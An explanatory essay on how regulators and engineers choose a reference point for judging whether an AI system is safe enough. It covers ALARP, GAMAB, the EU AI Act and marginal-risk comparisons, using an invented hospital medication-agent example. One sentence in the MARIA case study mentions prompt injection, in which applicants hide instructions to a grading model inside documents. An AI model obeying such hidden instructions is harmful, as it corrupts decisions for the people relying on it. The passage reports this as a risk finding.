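# Choosing the reference point for when an AI system is safe enough

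## What it means to call a system safe enough

Engineers and regulators call a system safe when its risk is acceptable, even if that risk isn't zero. Authorities approve aircraft, medicines and railways even though all of them sometimes kill people. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that renews prescriptions or drives a car will also sometimes cause harm, so whoever approves it has to decide how much harm is too much. To do so, they need a reference point to compare the system's risk with, such as the people who did the work before, the machine that the system replaces, or a limit fixed in advance. Many writers on AI call this a baseline. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is safe enough because they have chosen different reference points.

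The usual definition of safety comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for committees that draft safety standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. "Tolerable" and "acceptable" are synonyms here. ISO/IEC regard the everyday sense of "safe", protected from all hazards, as a misunderstanding. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", since a buyer may take "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies the definition to AI in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025). He defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and traces the idea to William Lowrance's 1976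 work on acceptable risk.

Judging whether a system is acceptably safe requires a comparison. ISO/IEC let drafters base the tolerable level of risk on society's values, the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and its cost-effectiveness and fitness for purpose. Most of these can't be determined by measuring the product alone. Drafters may also evaluate a risk by comparing the product with similar ones. They need to review the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable, so a product can stop being safe enough without changing. Habli reduces acceptability to two questions, acceptable to whom and given what else, and the reference point is the answer to the second.

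Even a fixed numerical limit, which refers only to the system, probably rests on a comparison. Somebody had to pick the number, and it is hard to see how they could defend it without pointing to other risks that people already accept, or to what would have to be given up to reach a lower one.

### Kinds of risk, with an example

ISO/IEC defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses nearly the same words. Habli's technical definition is narrower. It defines risk as the *product* of likelihood and severity, which gives the expected harm, or the average over many years. The difference matters for rare disasters. A product treats a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to one death every year, whereas a "combination" leaves room to give the disaster more weight.

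This example and its figures are invented. A hospital uses an AI agent to renew the regular medication of 200,000 patients. Ordinary errors, such as a wrong dose for one patient, cause 2 deaths a year. The same software handles every renewal, so a shared fault could also affect many of them at once. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that such a fault kills 1,000 patients, which adds 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 expected death a year, for an expected total of 3.

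There are three other ways to get the same work done for the same patients:

| Who or what renews the medication | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| The new agent | 3 (2 from ordinary errors, 1 from the shared fault) |
| Hospital staff | 4 |
| The older software | 2.5 |
| A rival company's agent, already on sale | 3.5 |

The 3 is an average that would never appear in the hospital's records. The hospital would count about 2 deaths in 999 years out of 1,000, and about 1,002 in the remaining year.

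Risk managers distinguish the risk before anyone adds safeguards (inherent risk) from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place (residual risk). The agent's 3 deaths a year are residual risk because the figure is for the agent with its present safeguards running. Approval decisions are normally about residual risk.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given source kills a particular exposed person. If all patients are equally exposed, the agent's individual risk is 3 in 200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 a year. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people. Here, the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 1,000 a year. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same system. The shared fault adds only 1 in 200,000 to each patient's yearly risk, half of what ordinary errors add, but that figure doesn't show that the fault could kill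 1,000 patients at once.

Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, which for the agent is 3 deaths a year. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a stated baseline, so it can't be calculated without one. The same agent has a marginal risk of −1 death a year compared with hospital staff, +0.5 compared with the older software, and −0.5 compared with the rival's agent.

The choice of baseline matters because AI developers use different ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed how developers of the most capable models judge risk and found that many organisations now rely on marginal risk. The baselines these organisations use include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model, so two developers who each report a low marginal risk may be reporting quite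 different things. Most mature safety-critical industries instead compare residual risk with criteria set beforehand.

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and its developer does not fix its uses in advance. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision. Article 3 does not define this term.

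Both properties make the figures in the table harder to estimate for real systems. For a system with one stated purpose, engineers can list the ways it might cause harm and estimate the likelihood of each, which Habli calls feasible though challenging. With general-purpose models, he argues, developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context, and the organisations that deploy the models rarely have enough access to the model or its training data to estimate the likelihood of harm. Agents add a further difficulty because an early mistake can shape later steps. The hospital example avoids these problems by assuming one task and known numbers. It also counts only deaths, although ISO/IEC's definition of harm includes injury and damage to property or the environment. In a real hospital, every figure would have wide error bars, especially the 1 in 1,000.

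### Six reference points

Safety engineers had named several reference points long before anyone needed them for AI. In a 2018 blog post, Koopman, who works on embedded software safety at Carnegie Mellon University, urged people to try the established principles before making up their own. His list includes the first, second and fifth entries below.

- The cost of further safeguards: developers keep reducing the risk until another step would cost grossly more than it is worth, a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").
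- The system it replaces: taken as a whole, the new system must be at least as safe as the existing equivalent, which French railway engineers call GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*).
- Other AI models: a new model is acceptable if it adds little or no risk to what the models already available pose.
- A human: the machine must do no more harm than people doing the same task.
- The natural risk of death: a technology may add only a small fraction to the lowest death rate of any age group, a principle called MEM (minimum endogenous mortality).
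- A fixed limit: the risk must stay below a ceiling that someone set in advance, or, for many AI models, below a level of ability that stands in for the risk.

Koopman also lists two German principles. *Mindestens gleiche Sicherheit* ("at least the same safety") resembles GAMAB but applies to single departures from accepted practice. *Nicht mehr als unvermeidbar* ("not more than unavoidable") requires reasonable safety measures at reasonable cost, much as ALARP does.

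*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) reports growing attention in automated driving to a "positive risk balance", which requires an automated car to perform statistically better than human drivers. The study lists this criterion alongside ALARP, GAMAB and MEM, and stresses that "safe enough" is an argument and not just a number. That seems right for all six reference points. Even with perfect figures for the hospital agent, someone would still have to argue that staff, the older software, or a yearly limit on deaths is the right comparison.

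The natural risk of death (MEM) and the fixed limit are absolute reference points, because they apply to a system's total risk. If the hospital adopted either of them, it would need only the agent's own figures and the ceiling, not the rest of the table. The other four are relative, because they compare the system with an alternative, which may be the older software, a competing model, a human or, for ALARP, a safer and more expensive version of the same system. This division is a little rough, since ALARP in practice usually comes with an upper limit beyond which no cost saving can justify the risk, and MEM derives its ceiling from a comparison with nature.

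A relative judgement of a system's safety can change even when the system doesn't. Suppose the rival company improves its agent from 3.5 deaths a year to 2. The hospital's agent still causes 3, so an absolute limit would treat it as before, but its marginal risk against the rival has risen from −0.5 to +1 deaths a year. A relative standard therefore becomes stricter as technology improves, and looser if the alternatives get worse.

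### What current AI rules ask for

The law has mostly not settled which reference point applies to AI. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, employment and law enforcement, to manage risk. Under *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, they must take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article gives no comparison for judging this. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, but the article sets no threshold itself.

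The drafting history shows that legislators knew of the gap. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, would have made providers reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable. They argued that it left no room for cost and that, because nobody can say where "possible" ends, it would tempt companies to stop at an arbitrary point without a principled reason. They favoured the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and the weighing of costs against benefits, but held that judgements of acceptability are value-laden whatever the wording. The final text replaces "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible", which governs how hard a provider must try to reduce risk when designing the system but does not settle how much risk may remain afterwards.

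The duty has not yet taken effect. The EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems through an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, which did not change the wording of Article 9 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The obligations will apply to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The EU has a separate voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, republished by the Future of Life Institute, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

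The original version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models), prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The statute defined "critical harm" but not "unreasonable risk", which, as a commentary on JD Supra pointed out, left that question to later regulation or litigation. The question is now moot because legislators removed the prohibition in 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The text that the New York State Senate publishes instead requires large developers to write and follow a public framework in which they define their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

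In May 2026, New York senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would take part of that choice away from the companies. According to Legilist's summary of the bill, *S 10456* (2026), a state office would set minimum standards for the frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The summary gives no reference point for "unreasonable", so the office would presumably have to choose one.

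## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP rule requires a company to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The rule grew out of British law on dangerous workplaces, which sets out in some detail what counts as a cost and when a company may stop.

### From a mine road to three bands of risk

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and escapes the duty only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

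The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gave employers general duties to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, applies the same tests to that phrase as to ALARP. Numerical guidelines came later, after Sir Frank Layfield, reporting in 1986 on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so for nuclear power stations in 1988, and *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the scheme to every hazard under the Act.

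The 2001 document sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits. For individual risk, this band starts at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Risks below 1 in a million a year, for either group, are "broadly acceptable". HSE does not usually press for further reductions there, although employers must still take any reasonably practicable step. Risks in between are "tolerable" only if they are ALARP. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that society will live with a risk to secure some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, whereas ISO/IEC uses it to mean "acceptable".

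HSE defends the lower boundary by comparing it with the background risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. It concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because the risks in most industries are well below them. Construction workers, for example, faced a risk of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines to be read with common sense.

Applied to the 200,000 patients in the hospital example, the limits for the public look like this:

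| Band | Yearly chance of death per person | Deaths a year among 200,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 10,000 | more than 20 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 to 20 |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | fewer than 0.2 |

The agent's 3 expected deaths a year put it in the middle band, so the hospital must show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. This result doesn't show whether the shared fault is within HSE's separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

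### The gross disproportion test

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft in which a pipeline operators' association summarises HSE's view, gives the test as a formula. A safeguard is not worth doing if

cost ÷ benefit > 1 × DF

where DF is the "disproportion factor". A factor of 1 would make this ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and anything higher tilts the decision towards safety. The draft says only that the factor runs "upwards of 1". HSE has no algorithm for choosing it, but believes that it should rise with the risk and should reflect the chance of many people dying at once.

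Estimating the benefit requires a monetary value for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure taken from road safety, and doubled it for deaths from cancer. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. It is not the price of a known person's life.

Suppose that, for the hospital, preventing a death is worth £2 million and the factor is 3. Both figures are invented, like the rest of the example. A new safeguard would halve the chance of the shared fault, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year, and so prevent 0.5 expected deaths a year. That benefit is worth 0.5 × £2 million = £1 million a year, which the factor raises to £3 million. The hospital must install the safeguard if it costs up to £3 million a year and may decline it if it costs more. Being unable to afford it is not an excuse, because HSE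 excludes the duty holder's ability to pay.

The £3 million figure depends heavily on the chance of the shared fault, which nobody can observe directly. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the same safeguard would prevent only 0.05 deaths a year, and the hospital would have to spend at most £300,000 on it.

The test also applies to alternatives to the agent. If several options pass, HSE expects the duty holder to choose the one with the lowest residual risk, and will not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. The older software causes 2.5 deaths a year, 0.5 fewer than the agent. The hospital would therefore have to go back to the older software, unless doing so would cost over £3 million a year more or the hospital first fitted the safeguard, which would reduce deaths from the agent to 2.5 a year as well.

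British lawyers disagree about whether the bias towards safety belongs in the law. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites a 2011 case in which a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm had urged a government taskforce on nuclear regulation to replace the test with plain proportionality, and the taskforce recommended this in November 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blames a culture of "extreme risk aversion" in the nuclear sector. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, with any changes due before the end of 2026. In the hospital example, plain proportionality (a factor of 1) would cut the most that the hospital must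 spend on the safeguard from £3 million to £1 million a year.

### "As far as possible" in the EU AI Act

European legislators had a similar argument about cost when they drafted Article 9 of the AI Act. Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace the phrase "as far as possible" in the first draft to EU rules on medical devices. Those rules soften the phrase with a definition under which a manufacturer need not reduce a risk further if that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The draft AI Act left out that definition.

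A strict reading had already caused problems in the medical device industry. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP. A revised version then required manufacturers to reduce every risk without "room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI companies to behave in the same way, in which case a rule against weighing costs would mostly lead companies to hide that they were doing so.

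The "reasonableness" they preferred is a standard from negligence law, where courts weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and the effect of precautions on the usefulness of the activity. The fourth factor explains why nobody imposes a speed limit of 5 km/h. Reasonableness is somewhat weaker than ALARP because courts use it to avoid obvious disproportion in either direction, whereas the *Edwards* test is designed to favour safety.

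The adopted article is a compromise between the drafts. Its "technically feasible" comes from Parliament, which had also proposed that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text drops "reasonably" from that phrase. It also keeps the Council's proposal to cover only risks that providers may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. That word could perhaps let providers consider cost, but Article 9 sets no ratio of cost to benefit and has no provision for rejecting a safeguard as too expensive. Suppose that a safeguard for the hospital's agent cost £30 million a year and prevented 0.5 deaths. ALARP would clearly not require it, but a literal reading of "technically feasible" might if the agent counted as high-risk. Regulators haven't had to settle this because the obligations don't apply yet.

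### ALARP for a narrow model and for frontier models

For a model with one well-defined task, engineers can do the whole calculation. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of them at HSE, trained a neural network to sort radiographs (X-ray images) of welds into sound welds and three kinds of defect. The network classified 231 of 246 test images correctly but passed 9 defective welds as sound.

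The study measured the model's risk as an expected cost. For each true state of a weld, it multiplied the probability of each possible answer from the model by the cost of acting on that answer, then added the results. It compared the model working alone with an inspector who checks every image for £350, and with a hybrid in which the inspector checks only images where the model reports one of the two more serious defects. For a sound weld, the hybrid costs about £44 and the inspector £350. For a cracked weld, the hybrid costs about £3,441 and the inspector £1,350, because the model sometimes misses a crack and the weld later fails. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is the better choice only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The study assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which makes the comparison less favourable to the model than it would be in practice.

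Di Francesco and colleagues then worked out when to stop testing the model. They compared the expected cost of the best strategy today with the expected cost if the operator could first learn the model's true error rates. The difference is the most that further testing could be worth. This was £5,107 for 100 radiographs of welds with "lack of penetration", a defect in which weld metal is missing from the joint. More testing was worth most for this defect, even though the model had classified all 60 test images of it correctly, because the strategies had similar expected costs and a small change in the estimated error rate could change which was best.

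Under this method, the risk is ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth. This is a factor of 1, with no bias towards safety, so the rule is looser than the one in *Edwards*. A factor of 3 would raise the ceiling on testing costs to about £15,300. The larger obstacle to using the method on general-purpose AI is that it assumes four possible states of a weld, a price for each mistake, and test images that resemble the ones the model will see in use. Nobody can list the possible states for a model that millions of people use for different purposes.

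Work on the most capable models has therefore been mostly qualitative. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed for these models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The review found that most of the proposed cases focus on the moment of deployment and rely on tests that detected no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers instead argue that an engine is safe by citing the design decisions they made to reduce danger, and tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, by recording from the start how they removed or reduced each hazard and who accepted the risk that remained.

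A developer who makes an ALARP argument claims that no further safeguard is reasonably practicable, so it has to keep a record of which safeguards it considered and why it rejected each one. Even clean results from good tests can't show this.

### Who owes the duty, and what counts as a cost

British law puts the duty on whoever creates the risk, and the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* restates this principle for the nuclear industry. HSE limits this duty to risks that the duty holder can control or whose consequences it can mitigate. A mine's owner controls nearly everything that affects its safety, but control over the hospital's agent is split. The company that trained the underlying model can retrain it, a second company may have built the agent, and the hospital decides whether a pharmacist checks each renewal. Each of them could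 truthfully say that another party controls the cheapest safeguard.

HSE's guidance partly addresses this problem by telling duty holders to assess the overall risk rather than one hazard or location at a time. For AI, this would probably require a law that says which company must make that assessment and obliges the others to supply information. Feakins and colleagues assume a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the remaining risk, which works inside one company but doesn't settle how responsibility is divided between several. Open-weight models are harder still, because once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer add safeguards to every copy. Most of the reasonably practicable steps therefore have to come before release.

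Costs are also less clear than in a mine. AI developers often say that caution mainly causes delay, which could mean lost revenue, lost ground to competitors, or later benefits for users. HSE's rules treat these differently. Duty holders may count productivity losses and the cost of a temporary shutdown, so revenue lost while a company fixes its system would probably qualify, but lost market share probably would not. HSE tells duty holders to exclude gains that depend on the state of the market when they add up what a safeguard saves them, and consistency suggests excluding such losses too. HSE also wants a level playing field, and if every developer must install the same safeguards, none should lose much ground by doing so. That argument is weaker when some competitors operate under laws that don't impose the duty.

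Benefits to other people are the hardest case. HSE says that a railway operator need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. The operator can't control those choices, and HSE leaves such effects to government. On this view, an AI developer should not defend a quick release by pointing to lives its model might save elsewhere.

Within one hospital, however, ignoring delay would give a bad answer. Suppose the hospital had to switch the agent off for a year to build the safeguard, and staff took over. Staff cause 4 deaths a year and the agent causes 3, so the delay would cause one extra expected death. The safeguard prevents 0.5 deaths a year, so it would take two years to offset that. HSE's guidance can account for this. HSE tells duty holders to subtract from a safeguard's benefit any risk it transfers to other people from the same hazard,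 which here is a medication error. HSE also expects them to keep shutdowns short, for instance by doing the work during planned maintenance.

British policy is moving towards counting wider benefits. The UK government plans to let its nuclear regulator consider national security, climate and economic growth, arguing that "delay has a cost". AI companies could make a similar argument. But under the nuclear plan, a public regulator would make these judgements, whereas a developer weighing the social value of its own product against the cost of its safeguards would have a conflict of interest.

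### Good practice that changes every year

Most ALARP decisions in Britain involve no calculation. HSE says its inspectors mainly compare what a company does with "relevant good practice", meaning codes and standards that the regulator already accepts. Whoever wrote the standard has in effect already weighed the risks against the costs of reducing them. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* adds that a company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is demonstrably at least as effective.

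Frontier AI doesn't yet have this shortcut because, as Feakins and colleagues note, it lacks the established regulations and standards from which engineers in other fields derive their safety requirements. Developers can't rely on copying competitors either, because HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of ALARP. That leaves explicit calculation, which HSE expects wherever good practice is missing, but the numbers available for a new kind of model are very poor.

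The principle can still work when technology changes quickly. HSE already tells companies to keep good practice under review, since new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. An annual review might be too slow for AI, but ALARP allows a shorter cycle. HSE also allows an old plant to carry more risk than a new one when refitting it would cost too much. AI companies could claim this allowance less often, because one software update can reach every copy of a model that the company still controls. I suspect they could not claim it at all for safeguards outside the model, such as a filter on its outputs. Retraining an old model, however, may well cost more than it is worth.

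### Harm without an upper bound

Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of doing this, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment "would appear to be infinite". They offer ALARP as a solution because it lets a risk owner deploy a system once measures to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

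If a harm is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability has infinite value. Cost divided by benefit is then zero for every safeguard with a finite price, so no safeguard is ever disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding them.

A very large finite value avoids the infinity, but the amount worth spending then depends on tiny changes in probability. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, at £2 million each, the loss is £16 quadrillion. With a factor of 3, a safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in a million would be worth up to £48 billion, and one that lowered it by 1 in a billion would be worth up to £48 million. Nobody can estimate a safeguard's effect on the chance of extinction precisely enough to tell these two cases apart. The £2 million figure is also doubtful here, because such figures come from what people will pay to avoid small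 risks to themselves.

Defenders of ALARP can reply that this treats the principle as pure cost-benefit analysis, a reading HSE rejects. HSE's top risk band rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. HSE also says that some consequences may be too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". The top band has had an effect in rare cases. For example, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because nobody could control exposure to it with confidence.

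This reply answers the objection that enough profit could justify any danger, but it is less helpful for deciding which AI systems fall in the top band. HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, applies to individual risk. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A model with a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of causing extinction would therefore fall within the limit, despite an expected 400,000 deaths a year. HSE would surely object, since it weighs societal concerns as well as individual risk, but it has no figure for such a case. But where the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and considers only the consequences. Taken literally, that would rule out any model for which someone could describe a credible route to extinction.

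Even with a well-chosen upper limit, a developer wouldn't know when to stop adding safeguards, because the duty to add them continues in the middle band below that limit. For extreme harms, the developer would also need a lower boundary, a probability small enough that regulators stop asking for more. HSE sets this boundary for individual risk at 1 in a million a year. Somebody would have to choose both boundaries for AI catastrophes, and comparing costs with benefits can't determine either one.

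## No worse than the system it replaces

French railway engineers judge a new system against the ones already running, so they don't have to put a price on preventing a death. Their principle, GAMAB, appears in EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety. According to *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, it requires every new guided transport system to offer a level of risk "globally at least as good as" that of any equivalent existing system. Guided transport means trains, metros, trams and other vehicles that follow a track. Ziosi and colleagues see the principle as a forerunner of the marginal-risk comparisons that AI developers now make.

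GAMAB includes no cost test. Because the older software is slightly safer, the hospital could not keep the agent under GAMAB, however much it cost to go back. Under ALARP, it could keep the agent if going back would cost too much. But once the agent was as safe as the older software, GAMAB would not require the hospital to add even a very cheap safeguard.

### What "taken as a whole" allows

Haugen and Rausand explain that the word "globally" allows risks to be distributed differently in the new system than in the old one. Suppose an old metro line causes 3 deaths a year in collisions and 1 at the doors, and a new line would cause 1 in collisions and 2 at the doors. The new line passes because it would cause 3 deaths a year in total instead of 4, even though deaths at the doors would double.

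French law now uses a close relative of GAMAB called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "overall at least equivalent"). *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide to applying it from STRMTG, the national regulator for guided transport, restricts what a company may offset. A company can make up for a weakness in one piece of equipment with a stronger piece elsewhere or with stricter maintenance. But it can't offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as a derailment or a fire, with fewer individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. STRMTG bases this on the severity of collective accidents and the public's aversion to them. A company also can't count the safety gained when travellers switch from cars to the new line. Roads are so dangerous that almost any railway would pass on that basis, and future lines would become less safe.

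Some engineers read the principle even more strictly. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), GAME lets a company depart from the existing system only if doing so introduces no new risks and increases no existing ones. The metro line with the worse doors fails under this reading.

### Why start from what people already accept

The risk of a system that has run for decades is arguably better evidence of what a society tolerates than a number that a committee picked. Passengers have used the system, inspectors have investigated its accidents, and politicians have had the chance to close it or pay for improvements. Haugen and Rausand state the underlying assumption that risks people have already accepted, if only implicitly, should stay acceptable.

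In *MARIA*, a framework for comparing AI systems with existing processes, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) observe that organisations rarely measure the risk of what they already do. They usually judge it acceptable because the existing process hasn't caused a major failure, or because they have nothing better. Such implicit acceptance is a much weaker basis for a reference point than a considered social judgement.

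The French rules deal with part of this problem. STRMTG accepts a reference system only after at least two years of service in which no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect. The new system must also take account of any standards that have changed since the old one was designed. Matching an unsafe system is therefore not enough, and the required level of safety can rise over time, whereas GAMAB's wording alone would allow it to stay the same.

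The other main argument for GAMAB is that differences are easier to measure than totals. According to *Railway applications* (2007), a technical report from the European standards body CENELEC, methods of this kind never calculate the resulting risk explicitly. Engineers instead derive a tolerable rate for each hazard from the performance of existing systems. Measurement errors that affect both systems equally tend to cancel. If the hospital recognises only half of the deaths that medication errors cause, it will undercount them for both the agent and the older software but still rank the two correctly.

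### The hospital agent against the older software

If all 2.5 deaths a year from the older software come from ordinary errors, the agent passes on the record the hospital can see, because its ordinary errors cause 2 deaths a year. The shared fault adds 1 expected death a year, which brings the agent's total to 3. GAMAB covers the whole risk, so the agent fails, but the hospital would struggle to discover this from experience.

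Two years of service, the French minimum for a reference system, would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of revealing the fault. The agent matches the older software when the yearly chance of the fault is 1 in 2,000, because 2 + 1,000/2,000 = 2.5. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than this, the hospital would need about 6,000 years of operation without the fault. Running the agent in many hospitals at once would help less than it seems, because all the copies run the same software and could fail together.

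Comparing even the ordinary errors by counting deaths would take a long time. Suppose that each system served 200,000 similar patients, and that deaths occurred independently. After *T* years the expected gap in deaths would be 0.5*T*, with a standard deviation of √(4.5*T*). The expected gap would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (1.96 standard deviations) after about 69 years. The hospital would have to compare something more common than deaths, such as wrong doses.

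STRMTG's restriction on offsetting can also change the result. If engineers cut the chance of the shared fault to 1 in 10,000, the agent's total would fall to 2.1 deaths a year, and it would pass on the plain reading of GAMAB. It would still fail under STRMTG's guide, because fewer individual deaths can't offset a collective accident that the older software could not cause. This seems too strict if the 1 in 10,000 figure is reliable, but I think it is reasonable when the figure is little more than a guess, since a company could otherwise justify a possible disaster with a number nobody can check.

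### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answers

Counting wrong doses requires knowing the right ones. Chen and colleagues at Australia's national science agency describe four situations in which the right answers are missing. They can be unknowable, as when a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done on bail. They can be delayed, as when a supplier's fraud is discovered years after the supplier was approved. They can be too expensive to establish for every case, or an organisation may withhold them because it would rather not track its reviewers' performance.

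MARIA therefore estimates the new system's marginal risk without first estimating the total risk of either system. The result is a list of differences, covering safety, security, fairness, privacy, cost and other measures, and not a single number. Evaluators choose from three kinds of measurement:

- Predictability: they run the same case many times, or reword it, and record how much the output varies. They treat a steadier system as less risky.
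- Capability: they compare benchmark scores, speed, and agreement with human reviewers.
- Interaction dominance: the two systems play games that a computer can score, such as trying to change each other's position or predict each other's next move.

A system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, evaluators record the systems as incomparable and specify which further tests could resolve the conflict. This rule is stricter than GAMAB, which allows a gain on one hazard to offset a loss on another.

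Chen and colleagues tried the first two of the method's four phases on an organisation that scores written applications. Two people grade each application, and a third steps in if their scores differ too much. The organisation was considering replacing one grader with a language model. The model's scores were stable over ten repeated runs, though slightly more sensitive than people's to changes in wording. It agreed with human graders less than they agreed with one another, and it showed a mild tendency to favour large vendors. It saved time but opened the process to prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions to the model inside a document.

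These results don't show which arrangement makes better decisions. If evaluators score an AI on its agreement with the current graders, it loses marks for correcting their mistakes. An agent that gives the same wrong dose every time would get a perfect score for consistency. In the case study, Chen and colleagues also assume that the existing process has a tolerable level of risk and that the AI adds no qualitatively new risks that would overwhelm existing safeguards, but whether the hospital's agent adds such risks is the point in dispute.

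Their advice to save expert checks for important cases where the systems disagree is more useful. Suppose the agent and the older software both process 10,000 past renewals and give different answers on 300. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the difference in their error counts. A pharmacist who checks the 300 can work out which system makes more mistakes, and how many more, without looking at the other 9,700. This is probably the best practical argument for measuring differences. Checking only the disagreements wouldn't reveal a shared fault that appears only in conditions missing from the past renewals, such as a corrupted update to the drug database.

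### Medical devices and their predicates

American regulators have cleared medical devices by comparison for decades, so we can see what happens when each approved product becomes the baseline for the next. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can sell a device once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

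Congress set up this system in 1976 and let devices already on sale serve as predicates, although the FDA had not reviewed them. The US Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the 510(k) process focuses on equivalence, not safety. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended replacing the process for much the same reason.

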